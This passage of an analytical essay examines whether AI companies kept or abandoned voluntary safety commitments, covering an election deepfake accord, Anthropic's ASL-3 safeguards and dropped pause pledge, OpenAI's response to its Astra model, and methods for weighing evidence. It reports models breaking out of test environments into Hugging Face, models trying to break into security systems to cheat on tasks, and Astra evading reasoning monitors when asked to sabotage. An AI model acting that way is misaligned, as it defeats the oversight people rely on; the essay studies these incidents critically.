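The accord covered only some of the ads that the Wesleyan researchers counted, so comparing the two elections does not show that it limited AI-generated ads in 2024 or that its end led to the increase in 2026. The researchers included broadcast television, whereas the companies had made promises about their own models and online platforms. A generated handshake is not deceptive election content under the accord's definition. The signatories had also promised to take care to protect satire, and Paxton's campaign might have claimed that the crayon was satire. Disclaimers were up to the advertisers, who had not signed the accord. Even if every signatory had fully followed the accord in 2026, many of these ads could still have run.

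AI tools also became more precise and easier to use between the two elections, and Bonn (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads*, describes the new ads as cheaper. Political consultants got used to AI, too. Greenwood cites a survey in which 83 per cent of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 per cent a year earlier.

Campaigns had also been wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly, according to a November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such concerns make campaigns slow to adopt new technology. He thought Republicans had moved first because their voters were more favourable to AI. By October, Republican advertisers had paid for 81 per cent of the ads and Democrats for 12 per cent. Ridout's account can explain that gap, but the end of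 the accord cannot, because it came on the same day for both parties.

None of this shows that the accord had no effect. ElevenLabs would not have helped a campaign clone an opponent's voice in 2024, and some campaigns may have given up at that point. To test whether the safeguards made a difference, researchers would need to know when each company dropped each one, as they did for the spraying on Bioko, and which tools made the ads. If a signatory's software refused a request in 2024 but accepted the same one in 2026, and the resulting ad ran, researchers could trace the ad to the lapsed safeguard. Provenance data could help identify the software, unless someone had stripped it from the file.

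The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024, but this is also weak evidence that the accord worked. PolitiFact notes that people spreading falsehoods still relied mostly on older methods, such as staged or misrepresented images, so they may not have needed AI, whether or not there was an accord.

### Expiry and abandonment

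The accord's commitments had expired by March 2025, so a signatory that stopped labelling AI-generated videos that month did not break the commitments it made in Munich. If it had stopped in September 2024 without saying so, while they were still in force, that would have been quiet abandonment. Meta lacked a war room during the accord's term, but this did not break the accord because the company had not promised one. Expired commitments also differ from the climate targets that disappeared, because the companies that set those targets still owed the public a result.

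The label applies to the promise, and a safeguard can outlast the promise behind it, as Google's ability to recognise its own images did. Ten of the 27 signatories, including Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also remained bound by the older White House commitments, which covered watermarking and had no end date. If one of the ten gave up watermarking in 2025, the accord's end date would be a weak defence.

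Letting a promise expire is reasonable when the reason for it has gone, when something else now deals with the risk, or when the people who made it have looked at the results and found them not worth the effort. The signatories justified the accord by the "exceptional year" of 2024, in which more than 40 countries and four billion people would have elections. That is a good argument for temporary measures such as extra staff on election nights, but a poor one for ending work on labels and provenance data, because elections continue every year. Germany voted in February 2025, less than two months after the accord ended, and Just Security reported that researchers had already found a Russian-linked network of websites spreading AI-generated disinformation there.

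By 2026, laws had replaced only part of the accord. Greenwood counts 30 states that require some kind of disclaimer on political ads containing AI content, but there was no federal rule. The accord's own progress updates came out two months before Americans voted, too early to include results from its largest test in the United States.

A short term still has advantages. Companies may agree to try for a year what they would never promise indefinitely, and a list of techniques written in 2024 would have needed updating anyway. The group of companies also needed to change. Warner wrote again on 16 March 2026 to ask for new measures against manipulated media. The 17 recipients (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) included Midjourney, Canva and Synthesia, which make tools for generating or editing images and video and had not signed the accord in Munich.

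These are reasons to write a new accord. In June 2026 the 24 organisations asked for something close to that, urging companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the old measures for future elections. Critics could fault a company for declining, but not for breaking a promise. If the original text had included a renewal date, each signatory would have had to decide whether to recommit before the accord ran out.

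## Commitments that were triggered and kept

Most of the AI safety promises that lapsed were voluntary, were judged only by the companies that made them, and carried no penalty for a breach. Companies have also kept promises with all three features, so these features alone don't explain the lapses.

The corporate climate targets show how studying only failed commitments can mislead. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,041 firms, all of which had reported their own progress. Of these, 633 met their targets, and 408 missed them or stopped reporting on them. Someone who studied only the 408 might conclude that self-reporting leads to failure, unaware that the other 633 had self-reported too. Self-reporting may still do harm, but this sample can't show whether it does, because it has no firms without self-reporting for comparison.

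Many AI safety promises are conditional, and a company has kept one in a meaningful sense only if the condition was met and the company then did what it had promised. Anthropic never had to pause training under its 2023 pledge, so its record of not breaking that pledge is weak evidence that it would have paused. Known cases of kept promises are also a biased sample, because a company that acts on a danger threshold usually announces it, while one that crossed a threshold and did nothing would have little reason to mention it.

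### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter of the two safety levels it had defined in detail. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2.

Anthropic could not determine that Opus 4 was far enough below the danger threshold to go without the new safeguards. As the company explained at the time, its policy required them in that case, even though it had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The concern was biological weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites a TIME article reporting that safety evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build them.

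Anthropic was ready because it had started putting the ASL-3 standard in place early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the standard, but the company started because it expected that a model released soon might.

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard is meant to stop people from using the model to cause a catastrophe. Under ASL-2, Anthropic had trained its models to refuse dangerous requests. It now added classifiers, separate programs that screen both requests and answers and block dangerous material. The security standard protects the model weights against sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, while ASL-2 had covered only opportunistic theft. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that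 one new measure was a limit on outbound network traffic, which makes it harder to copy the weights out of the company's systems.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had managed all this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no figure, and the costs of ASL-3 were "reasonable" relative to those of higher levels, which it thought might be impossible to reach without help. It also said that its classifiers had become more accurate, but not what share of attacks they stopped. Bounty hunters and Anthropic's own automated system were still finding jailbreaks in 2026, so the safeguards have not made misuse impossible.

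On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The old wording excused it from defending against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence agency. The new wording extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but if its security had already met the old standard, it had little reason to change the wording so close to the launch. Anthropic kept the revised commitment but may not have met the earlier version.

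Anthropic says it developed the classifiers to comply with its policy, though it has an interest in showing that the policy worked. The rule about doubtful cases is better evidence that the policy caused the company to act. The tests had not settled whether Opus 4 was dangerous, so a company without that rule could have released the model under the old safeguards and truthfully said that nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

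Some of Anthropic's competitors built similar filters. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its own models approached its "High" threshold for biology. Because OpenAI also had a written framework, its example does not show what a company without one would have done. Anthropic would probably have built some kind of filter even without its policy, but the policy seems to have made it build the filter earlier and apply it to a model whose danger was still in doubt.

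### What OpenAI had promised to do at "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (previously unknown security flaws) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

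OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at this level only until it had "specified" adequate safeguards, so it could in principle have ended the halt by finishing a document that described them. Another passage partly addresses this weakness by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development.

OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra, but on 18 August it was still planning the update.

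### What OpenAI paused

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the slowdown. OpenAI's own documents confirm it and describe several partial pauses, some of which began because other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July.

| What OpenAI paused | Main reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | It soon restored a restricted route, then reviewed each job separately |
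| Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on models meant for release, including some Astra training | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Possible Critical rating | Until each job complied; many were still on hold on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Need for stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |

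OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. The third appears in the original announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident and gave the date the large run restarted. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

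OpenAI continued smaller training runs on Astra under stricter controls, so it did not literally "halt further development". But it could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun in August, when it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. It could also argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards on the first day, since its announcement listed isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

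When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it also announced that its safeguards were good enough for release, so it never said it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. That was convenient for OpenAI, but a careful developer that started work on safeguards at the first warning would have had the same result.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leaders made the decision without needing outside approval.

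OpenAI seems to have applied the threshold strictly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which OpenAI's experts gave the model a browser's source code and standard tools but no hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so the experts asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those results to argue for a lower rating. In February's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it had interpreted an unclear rule in its own favour.

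### How well Astra's safeguards worked

The results were mostly good, with one important exception. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hacking requests disguised to get past a model's training, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because attacking programs had designed the requests to defeat earlier models. However, half of the requests came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

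OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a break-in 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

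Four outside firms that attacked the safeguards found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new ones in its own searches and then tried to block them.

The exception was monitoring, one of the main safeguards, which was less dependable on Astra, the first model that required it. OpenAI uses automated systems to read Astra's written reasoning, check its actions, and alert staff to anything suspicious. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. But Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task.

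OpenAI estimated that the monitoring also added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covered. The company did not give a total cost for its response, but wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Whether the framework made OpenAI act

OpenAI had several other reasons to slow down. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it had to secure its own systems whatever the framework required. American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Several senior safety staff had also recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

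The dates help to separate these motives. The incident led to the first restrictions and the two-week training pause. On 7 August, because of the conclusion it had reached about Astra the night before, OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and stopped any Astra work that did not meet the new security controls. In announcing these steps, OpenAI cited the framework, which required extra safeguards for a model that might be Critical.

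Anthropic offers a rough comparison. Its models had also entered outside systems during tests that summer, but in February it had dropped its own pledge to pause. On 14 August it concluded in a report that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Four days later OpenAI, which still had a rule about halting, described its pauses. This fits the idea that the rule mattered, but the incidents also differed. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, while Anthropic's had internet access because of a mistake.

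OpenAI's framework was also no longer purely voluntary, because ignoring a Critical result could have breached California's law on safety frameworks. The promise and the law probably both mattered, because California would have had little to enforce if OpenAI had never written down what it would do.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that, to meet it, AI would have to double the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, not just researchers' productivity. It revised the definition again in July. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

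The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. For a model that could speed up research this much, the policy as rewritten in February mainly requires disclosure and outside review. Anthropic must delay such a model only in limited circumstances, such as when it clearly has no close competitor.

Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before it had seen the effect in its current models. But the declaration was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause would have been. Anthropic also made it in a document for investors, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk like this regardless of its safety policy.

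A smaller promise provides clearer evidence. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6, even though it had judged the model to be below the research threshold then in force. Judging whether a new model is clearly better than an earlier one is much easier than judging whether it has crossed such a threshold.

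### Kept and lapsed promises compared

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Trigger | Who was responsible | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards (kept, after a late narrowing) | "Reasonable", by its own account | Inability to rule out danger | A designated executive | Came a year before the incidents of 2026 |
| OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model (largely kept) | Weeks of delay, plus monitoring | Inability to rule out danger | An advisory group and the company's leaders | Intense |
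| OpenAI's 20 per cent for superalignment (not delivered to the team) | A fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 | None; due over four years | Team leaders who did not control the chips | Little until they resigned |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (withdrawn) | Possibly years without a more powerful model | A danger threshold passed before safeguards were ready | The same executive role as for ASL-3 | Intense once Anthropic dropped it |

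The two Anthropic promises make the most useful comparison because they came from the same policy and had much the same people in charge. Who was in charge therefore cannot explain why Anthropic kept one and withdrew the other. A better explanation is how much each promise restricted the company. Anthropic could sell Opus 4 once the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, whereas a pause would have stopped it from developing stronger models until it met a standard that it doubted it could reach alone.

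Ownership may still have mattered at OpenAI. The Superalignment team had to ask for computing power, and managers could refuse. Astra's monitoring did not depend on such requests in the same way, because any work that did not meet the rules had to stop. So the people who wanted to use the model had their own reason to get the safeguards running.

Unclear thresholds did less damage than one might expect because both companies had rules that required them to act when in doubt. Neither was certain that its model was dangerous when it acted.

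Public alarm was not necessary for a commitment to be kept either, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 without pressure from a recent scandal. Public alarm may well have helped in OpenAI's case.

It is hard to tell whether the companies kept these promises because they cost less or because the danger was closer. Both companies kept promises about abilities that their models had or might already have, whereas the pause pledge and the Superalignment team were mainly about more powerful future systems. Staff may find it easier to spend money on a danger they can already see in test results. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a company's current model was plainly dangerous and the promised safeguard would take a year or more to build.

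## How to decide between failure and abandonment

No company in the main AI cases dropped a safeguard after showing that it did not work. Anthropic came closest when it gave up its pledge to pause, because it had good evidence that its danger thresholds were ambiguous. But that evidence was about when to pause, not whether pausing reduces risk.

### The cases compared

The table answers the five questions for each commitment, including two that companies kept or largely kept. High confidence means new documents would probably not change the verdict. Medium means one important document could change it, and low means a careful reader could reach a different verdict from the evidence already public.

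| Commitment | Specific enough to check? | Delivered share | Evidence that the safeguard did not work | What changed just before | Announced, with reasons? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 per cent for superalignment | In part | About 5–10 per cent on the strictest reading | Mixed results, which OpenAI did not cite | Sutskever lost influence, then he and Leike left | The closure, but not the shortfall | Delivery failure, possibly followed by withdrawal | Medium for delivery failure, low for withdrawal |
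| White House commitments of 2023 | Mostly not | Unknown | None | Nothing that explains most of the shortfall | No | Weak delivery at several companies | Medium for bug bounties, low for security |
| Seoul promise to publish a framework | Yes | 12 of 20 signatories | None | Summits turned away from safety | Rarely | Delivery failure by eight signatories | High for most |
| Seoul promise to follow the framework | Depends on the company's wording | Unknown | None | Companies released new models | OpenAI explained itself; Google and xAI answered critics | Possible breaches by all three | Medium for xAI, low for the others |
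| Anthropic's pledge to pause | In part | Nothing came due | None about pausing | Governments put competitiveness first | Yes, at length | Withdrawal by open revision | High |
| Election deepfake accord | Little except the end date | Unknown | Adobe doubted detection tools | The term ended | The end date was in the text | Expiry | High |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Yes | Full, by Anthropic's account | People still found jailbreaks | No lapse | The late narrowing was in the changelog | Kept, after a late narrowing | Medium |
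| OpenAI's safeguards at "Critical" | Mostly | Most; some training continued | Astra could sometimes evade monitors | No lapse | Yes | Largely kept | Medium |

The high-confidence verdicts come from public documents. Anyone can count published frameworks, read the accord's end date or compare two versions of Anthropic's policy. Verdicts that depend on what happened inside a company are less certain, because the companies that promised the safeguards also kept the records.

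The table contains no design failures, but that is weak evidence that the designs were good. A safeguard can fail because of its design only after somebody delivers it. OpenAI apparently never delivered the promised computing power, and Anthropic never had to pause. Nobody knows how fully the signatories of the White House commitments or the election accord did what they promised.

The departure of a sponsor explains less about these lapses than the word "abandonment" suggests. Companies were already falling short on the White House commitments before Biden left office, and Superalignment may have been short of chips before Sutskever lost his influence, so some of these commitments had too little support from the start. Anthropic's pledge had no outside sponsor, and the company's own leaders changed their minds.

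Critics also have more to argue with in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. Anthropic published its reasons, so Williams and Freund could test them against the old policy and the RAND report. OpenAI has not acknowledged a shortfall, so it has given no reason for one.

### Weighing the evidence in a single case

Political scientists use *process tracing* to explain a single event by asking which of several explanations best accounts for the detailed evidence about it. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, show how to do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For two rival explanations and two clues, the rule is:

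$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}_1 \times \text{likelihood ratio}_2$$

The *prior odds* are how much more likely one explanation is than the other before considering the clues. Each *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely a clue would be if the first explanation were true than if the second were. A researcher estimates it by assuming each explanation is true in turn and judging how surprising the clue would be.

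In the case of Superalignment, one explanation is that OpenAI withdrew from the commitment, and the other is that it cut the team's support because the research was going badly. All the numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

1. Start at even odds, 1 to 1.
2. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra computing power. Suppose this is four times likelier under withdrawal. It could also happen under the other explanation, since a company might refuse chips to a failing project. The odds are now 4 to 1.
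3. The team published a promising result in December 2023. Suppose this is twice as likely under withdrawal. The odds are now 8 to 1.

Odds of 8 to 1 mean a probability of 8/9, or about 89 per cent, that the explanation is withdrawal.

The published result gets a low ratio because a struggling team could still have published its best experiment. Burns and colleagues called their results "highly encouraging" but also wrote that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings. A reader who gives the second statement more weight might set the ratio at 1, leaving the odds at 4 to 1.

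Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive only when it favours one explanation by about 1,000 to 1. By that standard, odds of 8 to 1 can reasonably support a working opinion but not an accusation. The result also changes considerably with the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | New odds | Probability of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| The published result adds nothing once the refusals are known | 4 to 1 | 80% |
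| The published result is three times likelier under withdrawal, given the refusals | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| A third explanation is that OpenAI never gave the team proper support | 8 to 8 to 1 | 47% |
| A third explanation is that OpenAI withdrew support partly because of poor results | 8 to 6 to 1 | 53% as the only cause, 93% as at least part of the cause |

The second and third rows deal with clues that are not independent. Multiplying the ratios without adjustment is correct only if knowing about the refusals would not change how surprising the published result is. But a team that kept losing arguments about chips might have hurried to publish something impressive to win the next one. The refusals would then have partly caused the result, and the second ratio should be smaller. The adjustment can also go the other way. If the team got a promising result despite having few chips, the research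 may have been going better than the result alone suggests.

Witness accounts may not be independent either. Kahn had about six sources, and giving each a separate likelihood ratio of 4 would produce odds of 4,096 to 1. But people familiar with the same small team have probably discussed it with each other. For this reason, in a study of a Chilean tax reform, Fairfield and Charman counted matching statements from a former president and a finance ministry official as one piece of evidence.

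The fourth row matters most. The refusals and the published result are about equally likely whether OpenAI denied the team resources from the first day or supported it and then stopped. They are evidence against the idea that OpenAI lost faith in the research, but they cannot distinguish delivery failure from withdrawal.

The Chilean study had the same difficulty. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield had argued that a public appeal about inequality forced it to accept. Officials said that the opposition had blocked the same change several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged that this testimony favoured the appeal by 1,000 to 1 over the explanation that Chile's political institutions encouraged consensus, because the institutions had not changed. But it favoured the appeal by only about 2 to 1 over the explanation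 that the rich now had less money at stake. The strength of evidence depends on which explanations are being compared, so anyone who calls it "strong" should name the rival explanation it is strong against.

Bayes' rule in this form compares explanations that exclude one another, but lapses often have several causes, as Cohen and colleagues found when they sorted malaria resurgences. In the last row, withdrawal and poor results can both be true. OpenAI's leaders might have been unimpressed by the research and also glad to have the chips for products. Fairfield and Charman list such mixtures as separate explanations, such as "both, but mostly withdrawal". The probability that withdrawal was the only cause then falls to 53 per cent, while the probability that it was at least one of the causes rises to 93 per cent, so two people could cite different figures and still agree.

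Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers can make vague judgments look precise. They also note that their full analysis of this one case was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They think the method is more useful for finding where people disagree. If one person believes OpenAI withdrew support and another doubts it, they can check whether they differ over the prior odds, the refusals or the published result, then look for evidence on that point.

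For Superalignment, the most useful evidence would be the team's budget in each quarter. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, describes a *hoop test*, which an explanation must pass to remain a serious candidate. A company can withdraw support only if it first gave some, so if the team's share was equally tiny in every quarter, withdrawal fails the test and delivery failure is the better label.

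### Whether abandonment is itself a failure

Some people reject the whole distinction. They argue that a commitment that its sponsor can abandon was a bad commitment, so every abandonment is a failure. The argument has four premises:

1. The purpose of a commitment is to keep a safeguard in place when its sponsor would otherwise drop it.
2. Sponsors predictably lose interest, change leaders and come under pressure from rivals.
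3. Something has failed if it gives way under the predictable strain that it exists to withstand.
4. An abandoned commitment gave way under that strain.

It follows that an abandoned commitment has failed.

The second premise is hard to dispute, given what happened to malaria programmes that lost their donors. The third is reasonable as long as the strain was predictable, since people don't usually blame a vaccination programme's design if a war stops it.

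The first premise is the weak one because companies also make commitments for other reasons. Karnofsky hoped that policies like Anthropic's would give regulators practices to copy, and the White House commitments were a stopgap until regulation arrived. A promise can serve those purposes without binding anyone for long. But when a company tells the public that a promise will hold under pressure, as Anthropic did in its 2023 policy, people can fairly judge it by whether it held.

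The argument succeeds for promises of that kind, but its conclusion applies to the commitment, not the safeguard. The collapse of Anthropic's pledge shows that a voluntary promise did not bind the company, but it does not show that pausing would have been useless or that other promises are empty. Anthropic had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place under the same policy nine months before the rewrite, yet Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders concluded from the rewrite that AI companies' safety commitments in general are worthless.

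Medical researchers have a practical way to separate the two judgements. *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) describes a Brazilian trial that compared two treatments for acute respiratory failure, high-flow nasal oxygen and a form of ventilation that does not require a tube in the windpipe. Of 1,766 patients, 117 switched to the other treatment, some because they were getting worse and some because they could not tolerate their first.

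Researchers can analyse such a trial in two ways. An *intention-to-treat* analysis keeps every patient in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they ended up with, and so measures the effect of prescribing the treatment. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* calls this the effect of the "offer". A *per-protocol* analysis includes only the patients who stuck to their assigned treatment, and is meant to measure how well the treatment works when people follow it.

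Someone deciding whether to accept a company's promise in place of a law needs to know how much the promise will reduce risk, allowing for the chance that the company drops it. An engineer deciding whether to revive a lapsed safeguard instead needs to know how well it works while it is running.

These two answers can be far apart. Suppose a safeguard removes 80 per cent of a risk while it is in force, and has a 70 per cent chance each year of keeping its support. If the years are independent and nobody revives it after it lapses, the chance that it is still running after four years is:

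$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

Its expected reduction in risk after four years is 0.24 × 80 per cent, or about 19 per cent. The safeguard is excellent as taken but poor as assigned, because it will probably have been dropped by then. Even a perfect safeguard with the same support would have an expected reduction of only 24 per cent. One that removed just 40 per cent of the risk but had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year would do better, at about 33 per cent.

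The 80 per cent may also be too high. Ferreira and Tanni explain that patients who switch treatments are often the sickest, so leaving them out can make a treatment look better than it is. Similarly, companies are likely to drop a safeguard when it gets in the way most, which may be when their models are becoming more dangerous. Measurements taken only while the safeguard was running would then cover only the easier years.

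Researchers can use both analyses. Hernán, who develops statistical methods for trials like these, thinks intention-to-treat estimates are not enough and per-protocol estimates are also needed, but he warns that naive per-protocol estimates are dangerous. Both analyses are harder to do for AI commitments because nobody assigns the commitments at random, and companies that volunteer for a safeguard probably differ from those that don't.

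### When "it was never really tried" becomes an excuse

The distinction between delivery and design can also protect bad ideas, because supporters can blame every failure on delivery. A supporter of Superalignment can say that the team never received its promised 20 per cent of compute. If the team had received it and still failed, the supporter could have said that four years was too short or that OpenAI had hired the wrong people.

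The excuse that a programme was not delivered properly is sometimes true. Carroll and colleagues cite a parent-training programme that improved parenting significantly when staff delivered it faithfully, and much less when they did not. But they also cite a violence prevention programme that was delivered with high fidelity in only a little over half of cases. Real programmes usually fall short somewhere, so anyone who insists on perfect delivery can almost always find an excuse.

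The remedy is to decide in advance what counts as a fair trial and as success. *Method and Theory in Program Evaluation* discusses the work of the evaluator Joseph Wholey, who thought an evaluation was unlikely to be useful if a programme had unclear objectives, untestable assumptions or too few resources. Few AI commitments would have passed that test when companies announced them.

For the company that promised three weeks of outside testing, the agreement might read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

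- **Required delivery.** The laboratory gets the final model for at least 18 of the promised 21 days, at four out of every five releases. Days with an earlier version do not count.
- **Test of success.** The company secretly trains dangerous abilities into ten practice models, and the laboratory must find at least seven of them. This avoids waiting for a disaster to find out whether the testing works.
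- **If the laboratory gets its access and finds fewer than seven,** everyone calls it a design failure.
- **If the laboratory does not get its access,** the company has failed to deliver, and nobody draws a conclusion about the design.
- **If three companies try in good faith and none can provide the access,** everyone treats the design as impractical.

Without the last rule, supporters could keep blaming delivery indefinitely, even if no company could deliver in the way they wanted.

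Someone also has to measure delivery while the safeguard is running. *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial* describes a health trial that did this and corrected problems along the way, which made the trial more likely to test the underlying theory. A company that learned after two releases that its laboratory was getting only four days could fix the problem before the third release.

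The test of success has to specify the conditions as well as the score. Anthropic's AI agents, for example, did very well on two small models but made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4. If people choose the criterion after seeing the results, supporters and sceptics of the Superalignment team's idea can each cite the result that suits them. Anthropic also warned that such agents tend to exploit features of the models and datasets they are given, so a fair criterion would include models not used to develop the method.

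A criterion set in 2024 may be wrong for a model built in 2026. That is a good reason to revise it before the next round of tests, but not after the results are in.

### Accounts from companies and their critics

Most evidence about motives comes from people with a stake in the answer. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that a particular person said something as the evidence, then asking how likely that person would be to say it under each explanation.

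Anthropic's explanation for rewriting its policy is a good test case. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Competitive pressure is awkward for a safety-minded company to admit, which makes the statement more believable. But it also lets Anthropic blame rivals and governments, so the company might have said the same thing if other motives had mattered more. Drake Thomas's admission that employees had made the commitments sound ironclad deserves more weight, because it reflected badly on his own side.

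Critics have preferred explanations too. Salib (2024), a law professor, argued for abandonment in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, within days of Superalignment's closure. He did consider rival explanations, including that OpenAI had already solved the problem or had learned that its systems would never be dangerous enough for it to matter. He rejected them because Sutskever and Leike could have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable, so they had no need to defend an obsolete team.

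That is a sensible argument against the idea that the team was obsolete. His response to another possible explanation, that people at OpenAI honestly disagreed about the risks, is weaker. He wrote that even in that case, closing the team after ten months would be "wildly irresponsible". This criticizes OpenAI's conduct but does not make the disagreement any less likely to have been the cause.

Salib also relied heavily on the resignations. He thought that researchers who cared about safety would leave OpenAI only if it had clearly abandoned its commitment, because it was arguably the best place in the world for their work. But Sutskever had another reason to leave, because he had voted to fire the chief executive. Leike soon took up similar research at Anthropic, so he didn't have to give up that work by leaving. The resignations still support Salib's conclusion, but less strongly than he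 supposed.

Private notes from the time are usually better evidence than later interviews, though their writers also have interests. Tech Brew reports that the New Yorker's investigation of OpenAI drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI's charter required it to stop competing with any developer that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that developer instead. According to the notes, Amodei discovered as Microsoft's 2019 investment was closing that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. If so, OpenAI had given Microsoft the power to stop it from keeping this promise long before anyone needed it to. Checking the investment contract could settle the question without relying on Amodei's account.

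Former employees' silence can also mislead. Kahn reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. They also could not acknowledge that the clause existed. Altman said that he had been unaware of the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that it was changing the paperwork. But while staff believed the threat, a former employee would have kept quiet whether or not OpenAI had given the team too few chips, so the silence was almost no evidence either way.

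To settle the Superalignment case, an outsider would need four kinds of record:

- The total computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the amount the team received in each quarter. These would give the delivered share.
- Every request for extra computing power, with the decision and the reason, for all research teams. If OpenAI refused everyone at about the same rate, the refusals are hardly evidence of withdrawal, and the ratio of 4 in the worked example should be close to 1.
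- Messages or minutes from the people who set the budgets, written before the closure became public. Reasons that people gave at the time are harder to tailor to later criticism.
- The team's unpublished results, including the failures. A published paper is a poor guide to how the rest of the research was going.

Other commitments would need similar records. In the residential treatment programme for adolescents that Carroll and colleagues cite, evaluators could measure the shortfall because staff had logged their hours. An AI company could log testing days or computing power just as easily. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that companies proactively disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

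Outsiders can only ask for records that exist. Tech Brew notes that an independent investigation into the allegations behind Altman's 2023 removal never produced a written report.

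## Arrangements that keep commitments in force

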